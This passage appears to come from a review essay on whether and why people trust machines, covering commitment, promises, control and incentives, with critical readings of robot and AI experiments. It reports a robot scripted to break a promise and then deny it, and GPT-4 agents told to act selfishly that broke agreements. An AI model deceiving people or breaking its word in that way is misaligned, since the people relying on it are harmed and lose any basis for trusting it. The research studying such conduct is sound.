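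The two examples in the last row describe commitment in opposite directions. A driver who senses that the car is committed to her expects something of it, which is close to trusting it. If she instead feels committed to the car, the car depends on her, and she is in the trustee's position.

### Can a machine be committed to anything?

The philosopher Katherine Hawley (2014) argues that trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet that commitment. She uses this belief in a commitment to distinguish trust from mere reliance. We rely on chairs, but a chair that drops us has not betrayed us, as the University of St Andrews puts it in a summary of her work.

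Her account also explains distrust as believing that someone has a commitment but not relying on them to meet it. The driver doesn't rely on her neighbour to take her to work, but she doesn't distrust him either, because he never committed to doing so. Many theories of trust would not easily distinguish distrust from this lack of reliance. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (Tallant, 2017) argues against her account and suggests an amendment.

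Other philosophers think that trust depends on goodwill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones, who wrote in 1996 that we can rely on machinery but that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". According to the same article, Hawley denies that trust depends on the trustee's motives. On her view, the driver can trust a company even if it keeps its promises only to avoid a fine. A machine would then not need goodwill to be trusted, but it would still need a commitment.

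Michael and Salice discuss an objection that they call "But robots can't commit!" Being committed means sticking to a course when something more tempting comes along, but a robot always does whatever its program ranks highest, so it cannot resist temptation. If its program ranks keeping commitments highest, the robot seems to keep them because of its programming and not because it is committed. This argument may also rule out commitment in people, since a person who keeps a promise because she values keeping promises is also doing what she values most, and we still consider her committed.

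*Trust as a Solution to Human Vulnerability*, a paper on care robots, gives a different reason for doubt. Breaking a promise usually takes intent, and the paper argues that promises lose their significance with robots because robots fail people without meaning to.

Michael and Salice's pragmatic reply is that researchers only need to know what commitments people sense in order to predict their behaviour. People often act as if a commitment existed even when they would deny that it did. A man who picks up a ball while tidying may feel obliged to play fetch because his dog now expects it, and someone whose phone dies on the way to a party may be as angry as if it had betrayed him. The reply is enough for predicting behaviour, but it leaves open whether the trust is deserved. If a designer can produce a sense of commitment with a few well-chosen movements, people may rely on a robot that has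 done nothing to earn their trust.

One could also attribute the commitment to the maker. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that all trust in AI is "contractual". On their account, trusting a system means believing that it will uphold particular explicit or implicit contracts, such as being accurate or protecting privacy. They chose the word partly because it implies that the developer has an obligation. It also requires anyone who talks about trust to say what the system is trusted *to do*. In their example, a model is right only half the time on a two-way choice, but people can still reasonably trust it on some kinds of case if an explanation shows that it is usually right about those.

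But the maker is usually a company, and Hawley doubted that groups can be trusted at all. Her main reason, according to *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023), is that the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to groups. Someone who accepts both Hawley's account of trust and her doubts about groups cannot defend the idea of trusting a car by saying that we trust the carmaker. Jones, however, counts firms and government bodies among the things that have wills.

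Promise Theory, a framework for describing cooperation between agents of any kind, avoids these difficulties by requiring less for something to count as a promise. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) defines trust as the assessment that promises will be kept, and bases trustworthiness on the history of dealings with an agent. People trust promises because otherwise they would have to check up on them. Machines can easily qualify as trustees on this account, but a machine's perceived commitment becomes hard to separate from its perceived reliability, since people would judge both from its record. To separate them, an experiment has to vary the commitment while keeping the record the same.

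### Effort, patience and coordination

Michael and colleagues used iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a small child, to test whether the things that make people feel committed to one another also work with robots.

Székely, Powell and colleagues (2019), in *The Perception of a Robot Partner's Effort Elicits a Sense of Commitment*, had people in England play the computer game Snake with a partner. The player steered the snake left and right and the partner steered it up and down to collect apples. The apples earned nothing and appeared more and more slowly, so each round became duller until the player pressed a button to end it. The researchers told players that their partner was an iCub robot in Italy and showed them videos of it practising, but a simple program controlled the partner's moves.

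Before each round, the robot supposedly had to unlock the game by deciphering a captcha, a string of distorted characters. Easy captchas had 3 characters and took the robot 4 to 8 seconds, while hard ones had 12 and took 16 to 20 seconds. If the robot's effort made players feel committed, they should have played longer after the hard captchas. They did, playing for an average of 83.5 seconds, compared with 74.0 seconds after the easy ones.

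The published effect size for the 26 people analysed is 0.54, usually considered moderate. It measures the average difference relative to how much that difference varied from person to person. Relative to how much the playing times themselves varied, the effect is only about 0.2. Székely and colleagues left out six people who had not finished 16 rounds within the hour and were therefore probably the most persistent players.

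Effort may not explain the difference, because players also waited about 12 seconds longer before the hard rounds and may have played on to make the wait worthwhile. An earlier experiment by Székely and Michael counts against the waiting explanation. They used the same game but told players that their partner was an algorithm, and found no significant effect of effort. However, a significant result in one experiment and a non-significant result in another do not show that the effects differ. Showing that would require randomly assigning people to a "robot" or an "algorithm" partner and comparing the effects directly.

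Vignolo, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *A Humanoid Robot's Effortful Adaptation Boosts Partners' Commitment*, had 35 people interact face to face with an iCub robot. The robot taught them sequences of movements, and they taught it words by drawing the letters in the air. In one half of the session the robot was patient and took 39% longer when it had to repeat a sequence. In the other half it rushed and took 25% less time. The researchers expected people to reciprocate by slowing down more for the patient robot when it asked them to repeat a word. Overall, there was no clear sign that they did. A difference this large would arise about 41% of the time if the robot's manner had no effect.

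The claim in the paper's title rests on the finding that people's responses to the two versions of the robot depended on which one they met first. Those who met the rushed robot first kept slowing down for the patient one, while those who met the patient robot first stopped slowing down once it began to rush. Vignolo and colleagues conclude that people are sensitive to changes in a robot's commitment.

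The statistics don't support this. Everyone met both versions, so an interaction between version and order is arithmetically the same as a change from the first half of the session to the second. The significant interaction therefore shows only that people made less effort as the session went on. Effort fell by about 9 on the paper's speed measure when the robot had become more patient, and by about 16 when it had become less patient. But testing whether those two falls differ is the same as testing the overall effect of patience, which was not significant.

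The questionnaires give the hypothesis a little more support. People felt they had learned more from the patient robot and had a better relationship with it. Those were two of the ten measures on which the researchers had predicted a difference.

*Spatiotemporal Coordination Supports a Sense of Commitment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Vignolo, Sciutti and colleagues, 2019) tested coordination instead of effort. In this online study, 240 people watched a video of an iCub robot and a man called John putting away toys. In one version John passed each toy to the robot, and in the other they worked side by side. Viewers imagined themselves as John and said how long they would keep helping, whether they would answer their phone, and how long they would wait if the robot had to stop and recalibrate.

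None of the answers differed significantly between the two videos. The differences for helping and waiting were in the expected direction, with effect sizes of about 0.2. A study of 240 people would detect an effect that small only about a third of the time, so the result is weak evidence either way. Viewers who *perceived* more coordination said they would help and wait for longer, but perceived coordination explained only 5% to 6% of the variation in their answers. This correlation may arise simply because people who like robots give higher ratings to everything.

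### Does a robot's promise make people trust it?

Cominelli, Feri and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction*, tested promises in a game that meets the game theorists' conditions for trust. The trustor can stay out, which gives each player €5, or go in and let the trustee decide. If the trustee honours trust, it gets €10 and rolls a die that gives the trustor €12 five times out of six and nothing otherwise, an average of €10. If it betrays trust, it gets €14 and the trustor gets nothing. The trustor therefore breaks even, on average, when the probability that the trustee honours trust is one half.

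A promise to roll the die should make no difference to selfish players, because nothing enforces it. But many people dislike lying. If the discomfort of breaking the promise is equivalent to losing an amount *c*, betrayal is worth 14 − *c* to the trustee, and the temptation disappears if *c* is more than 4. The promise therefore changes the trustee's payoffs, and it should persuade a trustor who thinks it more likely than not that *c* is above 4. The experiment tests whether people would believe this of a robot.

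In Pisa, 162 people each met one of three trustees: a very lifelike humanoid robot with a woman's face, a box with lights and a loudspeaker, or the actress who had recorded the voice for both. The trustee's message either contained a promise ("Choose In and I will Roll. You have my word") or did not.

| Trustee | Trusted without a promise | Trusted after a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 76% of 25 people | 84% of 25 |
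| Box | 74% of 31 | 79% of 33 |
| Actress | 54% of 26 | 68% of 22 |

Trust was higher after a promise in all three groups, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With the groups combined, trust was 68% without a promise and 78% with one, which is still not a significant difference. The comparison may understate the effect of promises, because one of the messages counted as containing no promise was "Please choose IN, so we both earn more money". That comes close to saying that the trustee will roll.

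Cominelli and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a robot's promise increases trust among people who see the robot as very like a human. Among the 23 people who rated the robot as highly human-like, all 10 who heard a promise trusted it, as did 11 of the 13 who didn't hear one. The finding therefore depends on the two people who didn't trust the robot, and chance alone would put both in the group without a promise about 31% of the time. People also rated the robot after deciding whether to trust it, so their decision may have influenced the rating.

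The lower trust in the actress is surprising, but it probably doesn't generalize to other humans, because the researchers had told her to show no expression and dressed her in the robot's clothes and wig.

### What happens when a robot breaks its promise?

In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) had 82 people play a shooting game against a NAO robot called Echo. Before the third round, Echo promised not to use a weapon that would freeze the player's spaceship for 15 seconds. It then used the weapon, exclaiming to some players that it had hit the wrong button and gloating to others. After the round, it either apologised or denied using the weapon.

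In the next round, players could freeze Echo in return or take a different weapon, which earned them about 32 more points on average. How many chose revenge depended on what Echo had said:

- 14% when it blamed the wrong button and apologised
- 29% when it blamed the wrong button and then denied everything
- 30% when it gloated and apologised
- 60% when it gloated and then denied everything.

Revenge and distrust were only weakly related, though. On a questionnaire after the game, players who had taken revenge trusted Echo less (a correlation of −0.29), but the group that took revenge most often did not give significantly lower trust ratings than the others. Trust was highest, at 3.54 out of 7, when the robot blamed the wrong button and apologised. It was 2.73 when the robot blamed the button and then denied everything (an effect size of 0.89).

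Most players agreed that Echo had lied to them (the average rating was 5.6 out of 7), and those who agreed more strongly trusted it less (a correlation of −0.56). People don't think a chair has lied when it collapses, so these players seem to have treated Echo's promise as a real commitment, at least in the sense that matters for Michael and Salice's pragmatic reply. But Echo made and broke the same promise with everyone, so the experiment cannot show whether the promise made people trust it more, or whether they would have minded less if it had frozen them without promising anything.

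Twenty players said they had promised in return not to freeze Echo. Of these, 90% never froze it, compared with 52% of the other players, even though Echo had already broken its own promise. The 20 also trusted Echo more. Sebo and colleagues suggest that they may simply be trusting people who readily make and keep promises. Either way, keeping the promise shows how committed players were to the robot, not how committed they thought it was to them.

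Robots often promise to do better after a mistake. In the master's thesis *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026), people built block structures under the guidance of a robot or a human. The guide made a deliberate mistake, then apologised, explained it and promised to improve. Trust in the robot returned to its starting level, while trust in the human fell further and did not fully recover. The promise always came with an apology and an explanation, so its separate effect is unknown.

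### Promises by AI agents

Language models can negotiate in ordinary words, so they can make promises that no experimenter scripted. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,152 students in China to play the prisoner's dilemma with each other or with agents built on GPT-4, a model from 2023. Players exchanged messages before each choice and had a new partner in every round. The researchers instructed each agent to be cooperative, selfish or fair. A fair agent was meant to balance both sides' interests while slightly favoring its own.

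All three kinds of agent often reached agreements to cooperate. The cooperative agents always kept theirs, the fair ones occasionally broke them, and the selfish ones usually broke them. Among students who knew they were playing with a machine, only the fair agents got about as much cooperation as human partners did. Students cooperated less with the cooperative agents (an effect size of 0.52) and least with the selfish ones (0.97), so keeping promises does not by itself explain how much they cooperated.

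Wang and colleagues' results do not show that people trust a machine more if it sometimes breaks its word. The researchers stress that the results are correlational, and the agents differed in much more than how often they kept promises. The prisoner's dilemma is also not a trust situation, so even a student who was *certain* that a cooperative agent would keep its promise would have earned most by breaking her own. Many students may have broken their promises for this reason, since they rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy than human partners.

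The study weakens the argument that machines cannot break promises on purpose. People who read the agents' written reasoning found that the fair agents mostly broke agreements to avoid risk or an unequal result, while the selfish agents mostly did so to earn more. Whether or not this counts as full intent, it is very different from an accident, such as a care robot dropping a cup.

### Feeling committed to a machine is not trusting it

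Powell and Michael, in *Feeling committed to a robot*, distinguish trust, which is an expectation that one's partner will do its part, from a sense of commitment, which is a motivation to do one's own part. The two can have opposite effects on behavior. They imagine a driver whose cruise control works so well that she starts to daydream. The more she trusts it, the less she watches the road, but she would keep watching if she felt committed to the shared task.

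The experiments with iCub measured how long people would play, how patiently they would teach and how long they said they would help, which are all things a person does for the robot. The Snake players could lose only time, and none of the three studies asked people to let the robot decide something that mattered to them. Michael and Salice suggest that people who sense a robot's commitment will be more willing to rely on it in risky situations such as rescues or surgery, but these experiments did not test that hypothesis about trust.

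Among these studies, only the one by Cominelli and colleagues randomly assigned whether a machine made a promise and then measured whether people would risk money on the machine. 84% of people did so when the robot made a promise, compared with 76% when it didn't, a difference that could be a real effect or chance. A study would need about 390 people in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably, and this one had 25.

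## Does it matter how much control the machine has over the outcome?

A passenger in a driverless taxi depends on the car for her safety and can do almost nothing if it makes a mistake. A driver using a hands-off system at the same speed depends on similar software, but she can brake. A machine's control could therefore mean how far the outcome depends on it, or how little the person can do to monitor, correct or override it. Depending on a machine creates the need to trust it. Being able to step in may remove that need, or may persuade someone to trust the machine.

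Control affects how much trust a person needs, because someone who catches a machine's mistakes loses less from them. In Kreps's game the driver gets 10 if the company tests its updates and −5 if it skimps, so she should subscribe if the chance of testing is above one third. Suppose she watches the road and catches half the faults in time, which raises her payoff in those cases to 0. Her average payoff when the company skimps is then −2.5, and her break-even probability falls to one fifth, so she can rely on a company she trusts less. But if watching the road also takes away leisure she values at 2, whatever the company does, her payoffs become 8 and −4.5, and the break-even probability rises to 36%. With these numbers, watching is not worth the effort, because she would need a slightly more trustworthy company than if she didn't watch.

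### Does monitoring replace trust?

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought of trust as a way of coping with a future that holds far more possibilities than anyone can plan for. Luhmann's editors explain in *Trust and Power* (2017) that people who tried to consider every possibility would risk never acting, and that trust lets them ignore most of them. A driver who checks every manoeuvre gains little from a self-driving car. On this account, trust begins only when a person stops checking, which agrees with the philosophers who hold that close monitoring rules out trust.

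Castelfranchi and Falcone, in *Trust and control* (2000), accept this only for trust in a strict sense, meaning trust in the other party's own willingness and competence. They also describe a broader trust, the confidence a person needs before she will rely on someone else's action, and control can supply part of that confidence. For example, a driver who doubts the software may still have enough confidence in the software and the brake pedal together, although she then has to trust the pedal and her own reactions.

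They argue that control can even increase strict trust if it makes the other party more willing or more effective. This depends on the kind of control. Some controls aim to prevent mistakes or violations, such as a regulator's fine that gives a carmaker a reason to test. Others, such as a brake pedal, limit the damage after a mistake. Most users of machines have only the second kind, because watching a car does not make it drive better. People in organisations do respond to being watched, and research there finds both positive and negative effects. Lumineau, Long and colleagues (2023) describe how control and trust together can strengthen commitment and cooperation, because people understand the standards they have to meet and expect to benefit from meeting them. They add that some forms of control undermine trust.

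Much of this disagreement is about what "trust" means. The rest is the empirical question of whether people rely on a machine more, or think better of it, when they can correct it.

People who can intervene also don't always do so. The Airbus pilots and the crew of the *Royal Majesty*, whose accidents Lee and See describe, could have taken over and did not. Bainbridge (1983) warned that automating industrial processes may add to operators' problems instead of removing them, and discussed the usual practice of leaving operators to deal with abnormal conditions. An override that people are unlikely to use when needed might raise their trust without making them safer.

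### Interdependence as working together

Engineers who design robots for teamwork use "interdependence" in another sense. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, start from what each party can do. A party is dependent if it lacks any knowledge, skill, ability or resource it needs to do a job competently by itself. A robot that knows how to fetch a can of soda may still be dependent because its battery is low. Interdependence is the set of relationships the parties use to manage these dependencies in a joint activity, which is a sustained series of actions where what each party does depends on what the other does.

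Some of these dependencies are required. A cargo wagon cannot move without an engine, and the engine needs the wagon if the job is to move cargo. Others are optional, because one party could do the job alone but two could do it better together. For example, one person might warn another to watch her step or tell her it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they handle the optional kind. Their design method lists every task, who could perform it and who could support the performer. For a robot that recognises coffee mugs most of the time, the list would show that a person could make it more reliable.

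They want a machine in such a team to be *observable*, so that its partner can see its state and what it knows about the task. It should also be *predictable* enough for her to plan around its actions, and *directable*, so that she can influence what it does. They do not recommend maximizing each of these, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little. A relationship can also create problems as well as solve them. A blind person who gets a guide dog to help with navigation then needs a way to control where the dog leads.

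On this account, monitoring and directing a machine are part of working with it and need not show a lack of trust. Johnson and Bradshaw later argued that interdependence also helps people judge how trustworthy a machine is. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* extends the design method to check whether each way of sharing a task is feasible, given the team members' competence, their willingness and external factors.

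In Johnson and colleagues' view, Thibaut and Kelley's theory covers only one type of interdependence, in which one person's behaviour affects another's outcomes. People can be interdependent in this way without doing anything together, as when strangers in an investment game depend on each other for money.

Even when both senses apply, they divide cases differently. Suppose a rescuer gets 10 if she and a robot move a boulder together, and −2 if she tries the joint lift and the robot doesn't help. If she can't move it alone, the dependency is required, and walking away is worth 0. If she could move it alone, slowly, for a payoff of 6, the dependency is optional. Partner control, or how much the robot's conduct changes her payoff on average, is 6 in both cases, but her alternative differs. She should try the joint lift if the robot's chance of helping is more than one in six when the dependency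 is required, or more than two in three when it is optional. In payoff terms, a required dependency makes people willing to rely on a less reliable machine.

### A rescue with a robot partner

In *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*, Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues (2024) tested Johnson and Bradshaw's claim that interdependence helps people calibrate their trust. They recruited 80 people through contacts at their university, most of them aged 18 to 24. Each participant worked with a virtual agent, RescueBot, in a flooded, two-dimensional computer world. They had ten minutes to find eight injured victims and bring them to safety, for up to 36 points. The study compared four kinds of team, with 20 participants for each kind.

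| Team | Who could do what |
|---|---|
| Complete independence | Either could clear obstacles and rescue victims alone |
| Complementary independence | Only RescueBot could clear obstacles, and only the person could rescue victims |
| Optional interdependence | Either could do everything alone, but working together was four times as fast |
| Required interdependence | They had to do everything together |

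Heavy rain fell three times. Anyone caught outside lost ten points and could not move until it stopped. RescueBot gave advice before each downpour. Its advice was right the first and third times, but the second time it wrongly said to carry on working because the rain would be light. It then explained its mistake and apologized. Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale after each downpour.

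| Team | Trust after right advice | After wrong advice | After right advice again | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete independence | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | 0.42 |
| Complementary independence | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | 0.40 |
| Optional interdependence | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | 0.60 |
| Required interdependence | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | 0.69 |

Trust fell in every team after the wrong advice and then partly recovered. At the end, it was still significantly below its starting level only in the two kinds of team with joint actions. The pattern of change differed significantly between teams, and these differences accounted for about 4% of the variation in the ratings (generalised eta squared = 0.042).

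"Failed to recover" is misleading, though, because the people in required teams ended with the highest average trust of all. The teams with joint actions lost about 0.3 points more between the first rating and the last than the other teams did, and their higher starting point accounts for roughly nine tenths of that gap. Two minutes of working closely with RescueBot may have raised their trust, or they may have been slightly more trusting people. The difference in trust was not statistically significant at the start or at either later point.

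The correlations also need care, because RescueBot's accuracy, counted over all its advice so far, went from 100% to 50% to 67% for everyone. A high correlation means that people's ratings fell and rose strongly compared with the differences between people. Lee and See would call this good resolution, since trust changed when performance did. It does not show that anyone's *level* of trust was right, because the experiment did not establish what rating out of five a robot with 67% accuracy deserves.

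The biggest problem is that RescueBot's mistake was about the weather. This had nothing to do with the work the teams shared, and everyone depended on the forecast to the same extent. A mistake in the shared work, such as the robot letting go of its end of a boulder, would have tested the claim more directly.

The mistake may also have harmed people in some teams more than others. The published rates imply that 18 of the 20 people in required teams followed the wrong advice, compared with 15 in the complementary and optional teams and 12 in the independent teams. Verhagen and colleagues found no significant difference between teams in reliance or in injuries from the rain, so they attribute the pattern to interdependence itself. But with 20 people in each group, these tests could easily miss a real difference.

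The results also fit poorly with the payoff sense of interdependence. A person in a complementary team could not get past an obstacle without RescueBot, while a person in an optional team could do everything alone. If trust had depended on how much the machine affected the score, the complementary teams should have looked more like the required teams, but they looked like the independent ones. If anything mattered, it seems to have been doing things together with the machine. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that acting jointly with a machine feels riskier than relying on it for something one cannot do, but they did not measure how risky it felt.

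### Confidence in doing it oneself

Whether to rely on a machine also depends on how well one could do without it. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant with three controllers they could leave on automatic or operate by hand. Lee and Neville Moray published an article from this work under the same title in 1994. Their main conclusion was that operators tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and to switch to manual control when they trust themselves more.

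A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias towards automatic or manual control accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in how much operators used the controllers. Trust and self-confidence do not explain all of this, because the figure also includes the effect of individual bias, such as some people's preference for manual control. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results.

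In the payoff models, people who are confident in their own driving see it as a better alternative to the car, so they should demand more of the car. Two people may therefore agree on how often the car fails and still choose differently.

In another of the experiments, Lee found that operators monitored the automation more often when they distrusted it. This supports Luhmann's side of the argument, since people checked less when they trusted more, but it does not show that giving people more opportunity to check would lower their trust. Research with simulated pasteurisation plants has a mixed record. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists a failed attempt in 2021 to reproduce a related study by Bonnie Muir and Moray. That study examined people's trust in automation and their use of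 it, so the failure calls for some caution about Lee's results, although it did not test them directly.

### Adjusting, confirming and undoing

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. Allowing larger adjustments made little further difference.

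People seem to have wanted *some* say in the result. If they had wanted to adjust the forecasts only to limit their losses, they should have cared how much they could change. Those who could adjust the forecasts were also more likely to think the algorithm was better than they were, and to choose an algorithm again later. This is fairly good evidence that control can support trust as well as replace it.

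*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) describes a study that gave people three versions of a system that recognises medicines and records when someone has taken them. One version asked the user to confirm each entry. Another recorded it automatically but let the user undo it. The third started the recognition itself, recorded the result and offered no routine way to undo it. All three used the same recognition process, and the medicine containers were empty or held placebos.

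| | Confirm first | Automatic with undo | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and reliance (out of 5) | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.72 |
| Autonomy and control (out of 5) | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| Safety and reassurance (out of 5) | 4.22 | 4.09 | 3.22 |
| Interruption (out of 5, higher is worse) | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 |
| People who ranked it first | 12 | 17 | 3 |

Of the 53 people who answered the questionnaire, 32 had tried all three versions. The trust and autonomy ratings come from 27 people, and the other ratings from the 32. People trusted the version with undo significantly more than the fully automatic one, but the difference was only 0.28 points. The effect size (Kendall's W) was 0.14, on a scale where 1 means everyone ranked the three versions in the same order. Trust did not differ significantly between confirming first and undoing afterwards, so people may value being able to reverse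 an entry about as much as approving it beforehand.

The questionnaire makes some of these differences hard to interpret. The autonomy scale included an item on whether people could easily undo or override the system's actions, so a version without undo was bound to score badly on that item. The trust scale covered double-checking the output and knowing when to rely on the system, so it partly measured whether people had a chance to check the output.

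You and Zhou kept the machine's recognition the same, but a user who can correct mistakes will also end up with a more accurate record. Someone who trusted the version with undo more could have been making a sensible judgement about the reliability of the person and machine together.

Some of the 11 older adults whom You and Zhou interviewed preferred the fully automatic version, including people who mentioned poor memory, weak eyesight, shaking hands or difficulty pressing small buttons. For them, a confirmation step was another task they might fail at. Control is worth having only if a person can use it. The driver has a similar problem when catching faults takes more attention than it is worth.

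### Does it help if the robot seems to act alone?

A person may also care whether a machine acts by itself or a human steers it. Earlier findings on how autonomy affects trust in robots are mixed. *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust* (Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which trust tended to be higher for more autonomous robots, and another study in which trust dropped when robots did essential tasks without supervision. But more autonomous robots often behave differently, so these studies may be measuring the effect of the robots' behaviour rather than their autonomy.

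Fallahi and colleagues therefore changed only what people believed. They invited 33 people to a research house and told 16 of them that a Pepper robot was autonomous. They told the other 17 that a person was controlling it, and showed them the control room. A person was controlling it in both cases. The robot asked participants for identification, asked them to fill a cat's bowl, and invited them to play Sudoku and dance.

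| | Told it was autonomous | Told it was remotely controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Showed identification | 81% | 71% |
| Filled the bowl | 81% | 65% |
| Played Sudoku | 88% | 88% |
| Asked the robot for help with Sudoku | 63% | 76% |
| Danced | 44% | 47% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. With groups this small, the experiment would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 40 percentage points, so it cannot show that perceived autonomy has no effect on what people do.

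People did rate the "autonomous" robot as more sincere, at 6.36 compared with 5.16. This could be chance, since the researchers tested four aspects of trust and the difference would not be significant after a standard correction for four tests. It could also be because the groups differed in conscientiousness, or because an experimenter interrupted the remote-control group before each task to make a show of adjusting the robot. If the effect is real, people may attribute a remote-controlled robot's friendly words to its operator.

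### Separating control from reliability

None of these experiments changed only how much a person's payoff depended on the machine. Verhagen and colleagues kept RescueBot's accuracy constant and changed how people worked with it, not how many points depended on its advice. You and Zhou changed what the user could correct, and Fallahi and colleagues changed who people thought was in charge.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) offers indirect evidence that trust depends on outcomes as well as on the machine's performance. People reported their trust after every trial. When the automation failed, trust fell further if the final outcome was bad than if it was good. The machine's success also raised trust more when the person had failed at the task. People seem to judge a machine partly by the consequences of its errors. But the outcome also depended on the person's own performance, so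 comparing good and bad outcomes is not the same as varying the machine's control over them.

Razin and Feigh's 34 scenarios came closer to testing this, because their random payoffs gave the trustee more influence over some participants' outcomes than over others'. But the trustee's own payoffs were also random, and its behavior depended on them, so the chance that it would behave well varied too.

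A cleaner experiment would tell everyone how often the machine works and then pay some of them a bonus whenever it works, whether or not they had relied on it. This raises partner control by the size of the bonus and leaves own control and joint control unchanged. Someone who cares only about her expected payoff should ignore the bonus, since she gets it either way, but it would change Gottman's trust index. For the driver in Razin and Feigh's car example, a bonus of 0.35 would double her partner control and raise her index from 0.29 to 0.39, while her break-even probability stayed at 0.565. If people offered the bonus relied on the machine more, its control over the outcome would matter in a way that neither reliability nor expected payoff explains. Razin and Feigh's results give little reason to expect this, since partner control was the least useful of their measures by itself.

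## Do people respond to a machine's incentives to cooperate?

A trustee has an incentive to cooperate if it gains more by honouring trust than by betraying it. When the trustee is a machine, it is unclear whose gain counts. Programmers give a self-driving taxi's software an objective, such as finishing trips without collisions. The operator earns a fare for each trip, the manufacturer wants to sell more taxis, and an insurer pays for crashes. These interests can conflict. The insurer wants the car to wait for a wide gap in traffic, but the operator earns more if it takes a narrower one. Fining the operator does not change how the car drives until someone changes the software.

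People can reason about a machine's payoffs without believing that it wants anything. In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) described a money game to 299 people and asked how far they agreed with statements about the bots playing it. On a 100-point scale, average agreement was 26 that bots feel a desire or need for money, 65 that bots behave as if they preferred to have it, and 83 that humans desire or need it. Someone who thinks a bot acts as if it prefers money can use a payoff table to predict when it might not cooperate.

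### Trust or assurance?

The political theorist Russell Hardin described trust as *encapsulated interest*: I trust you because I think it is in your interest to serve mine, usually because you want our relationship to continue. Coinciding interests are not enough. A carmaker and a driver both lose if her car crashes, but the company encapsulates her interests only if it looks after them to keep her as a customer.

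Kreps's game shows how this can work. Suppose the driver renews her subscription every month until she finds that the company has skimped on testing, and that each month there is a chance *d* that she will still need a car the next month. A company that always tests can expect 10/(1 − *d*) in total, while one that skimps gets 15 once and then nothing. Skimping still earns more in any single month, but if *d* is above one third, the company expects to lose more from future renewals than it gains.

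The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi defined trust more narrowly, as an expectation based on the other party's character and intentions. He called an expectation based on that party's incentives *assurance*. If a large fine makes skimping unprofitable, the driver has assurance and does not need trust. Much of what Hardin called trust is assurance in Yamagishi's terms, including the driver's confidence in a company that wants her to renew.

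Hardin's account suggests that the driver can trust the company but not its software, which has no stake in keeping her as a customer. She should trust the company less if it has a monopoly, is about to close, or has already collected her money for the life of the car. On Yamagishi's account, a stronger incentive should make people more willing to rely on a machine without improving their opinion of anyone's intentions. Both accounts predict more reliance when the incentive is stronger, so an experiment that measures only reliance cannot show which is right.

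### Trusting machines with money

Yamagishi and colleagues devised the coin entrustment game to measure trust and cooperation separately. Two players start each round with 10 coins. Each entrusts between 1 and 10 of them to the other, then either keeps or returns the coins received. Returned coins are doubled. If A entrusts 3 coins and B entrusts 5, and both return them, A ends with 13 and B with 15. If A keeps B's coins while B returns A's, A ends with 18 and B with 5. A gains the 5 coins that B entrusted, so entrusting more coins gives the other player a stronger incentive to keep them in that round.

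Wu, Paeng and colleagues (2016), in *Trust and Cooperation in Human-Robot Decision Making*, had 230 people play 16 rounds online against "a robot opponent" or "a human opponent". The same algorithm controlled both opponents, and it was programmed to keep the player's coins in round eight if neither side had yet kept the other's. Both groups began by entrusting 5.0 coins on average. Just before round eight, they were entrusting 7.2 to the robot and 6.8 to the human. The two groups returned their opponent's coins about equally often.

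Wu and colleagues conclude that people come to trust robots more than humans. Their published statistic supports the narrower claim that the gap between the groups changed over the rounds, because its degrees of freedom match a test for that change. The partner presented as human also paused before moving while the robot did not, which may have affected how people played. In a smaller laboratory version with 32 students and a real NAO robot, the difference in trust was not significant.

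Online, players facing a "human" were also more likely to say they mainly wanted to beat their opponent (24%, compared with 9% of those facing a "robot"). They may therefore have held coins back from the human out of rivalry, even though people rated humans as slightly more trustworthy than robots.

Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018), in *Trust in Humans and Robots*, used the investment game with three kinds of trustee: a person, a robot whose earnings went to nobody, and a robot whose earnings went to a participant who made no decisions. They told investors that each robot picked its repayment at random from the amounts that human trustees had returned after receiving the same investment. Investors therefore faced roughly the same odds with all three trustees, which differed only in who made the decision and who received the earnings.

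In the trust game in *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), the first player can either stop, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then share, which gives each of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Trusting has the higher expected payoff if the chance of sharing is above 43%. The researchers told players that the AI was "being developed to be sensitive to outcomes of its decisions", much as people are, and programmed it to share as often as people had.

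*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) tested the increasingly common situation in which a language model decides on someone's behalf. An early version of ChatGPT made some participants' choices, and those participants received the payoffs. In the trust game, the sender could keep all 5 units or send 2, which were tripled to 6, and the trustee could return any part of the 6.

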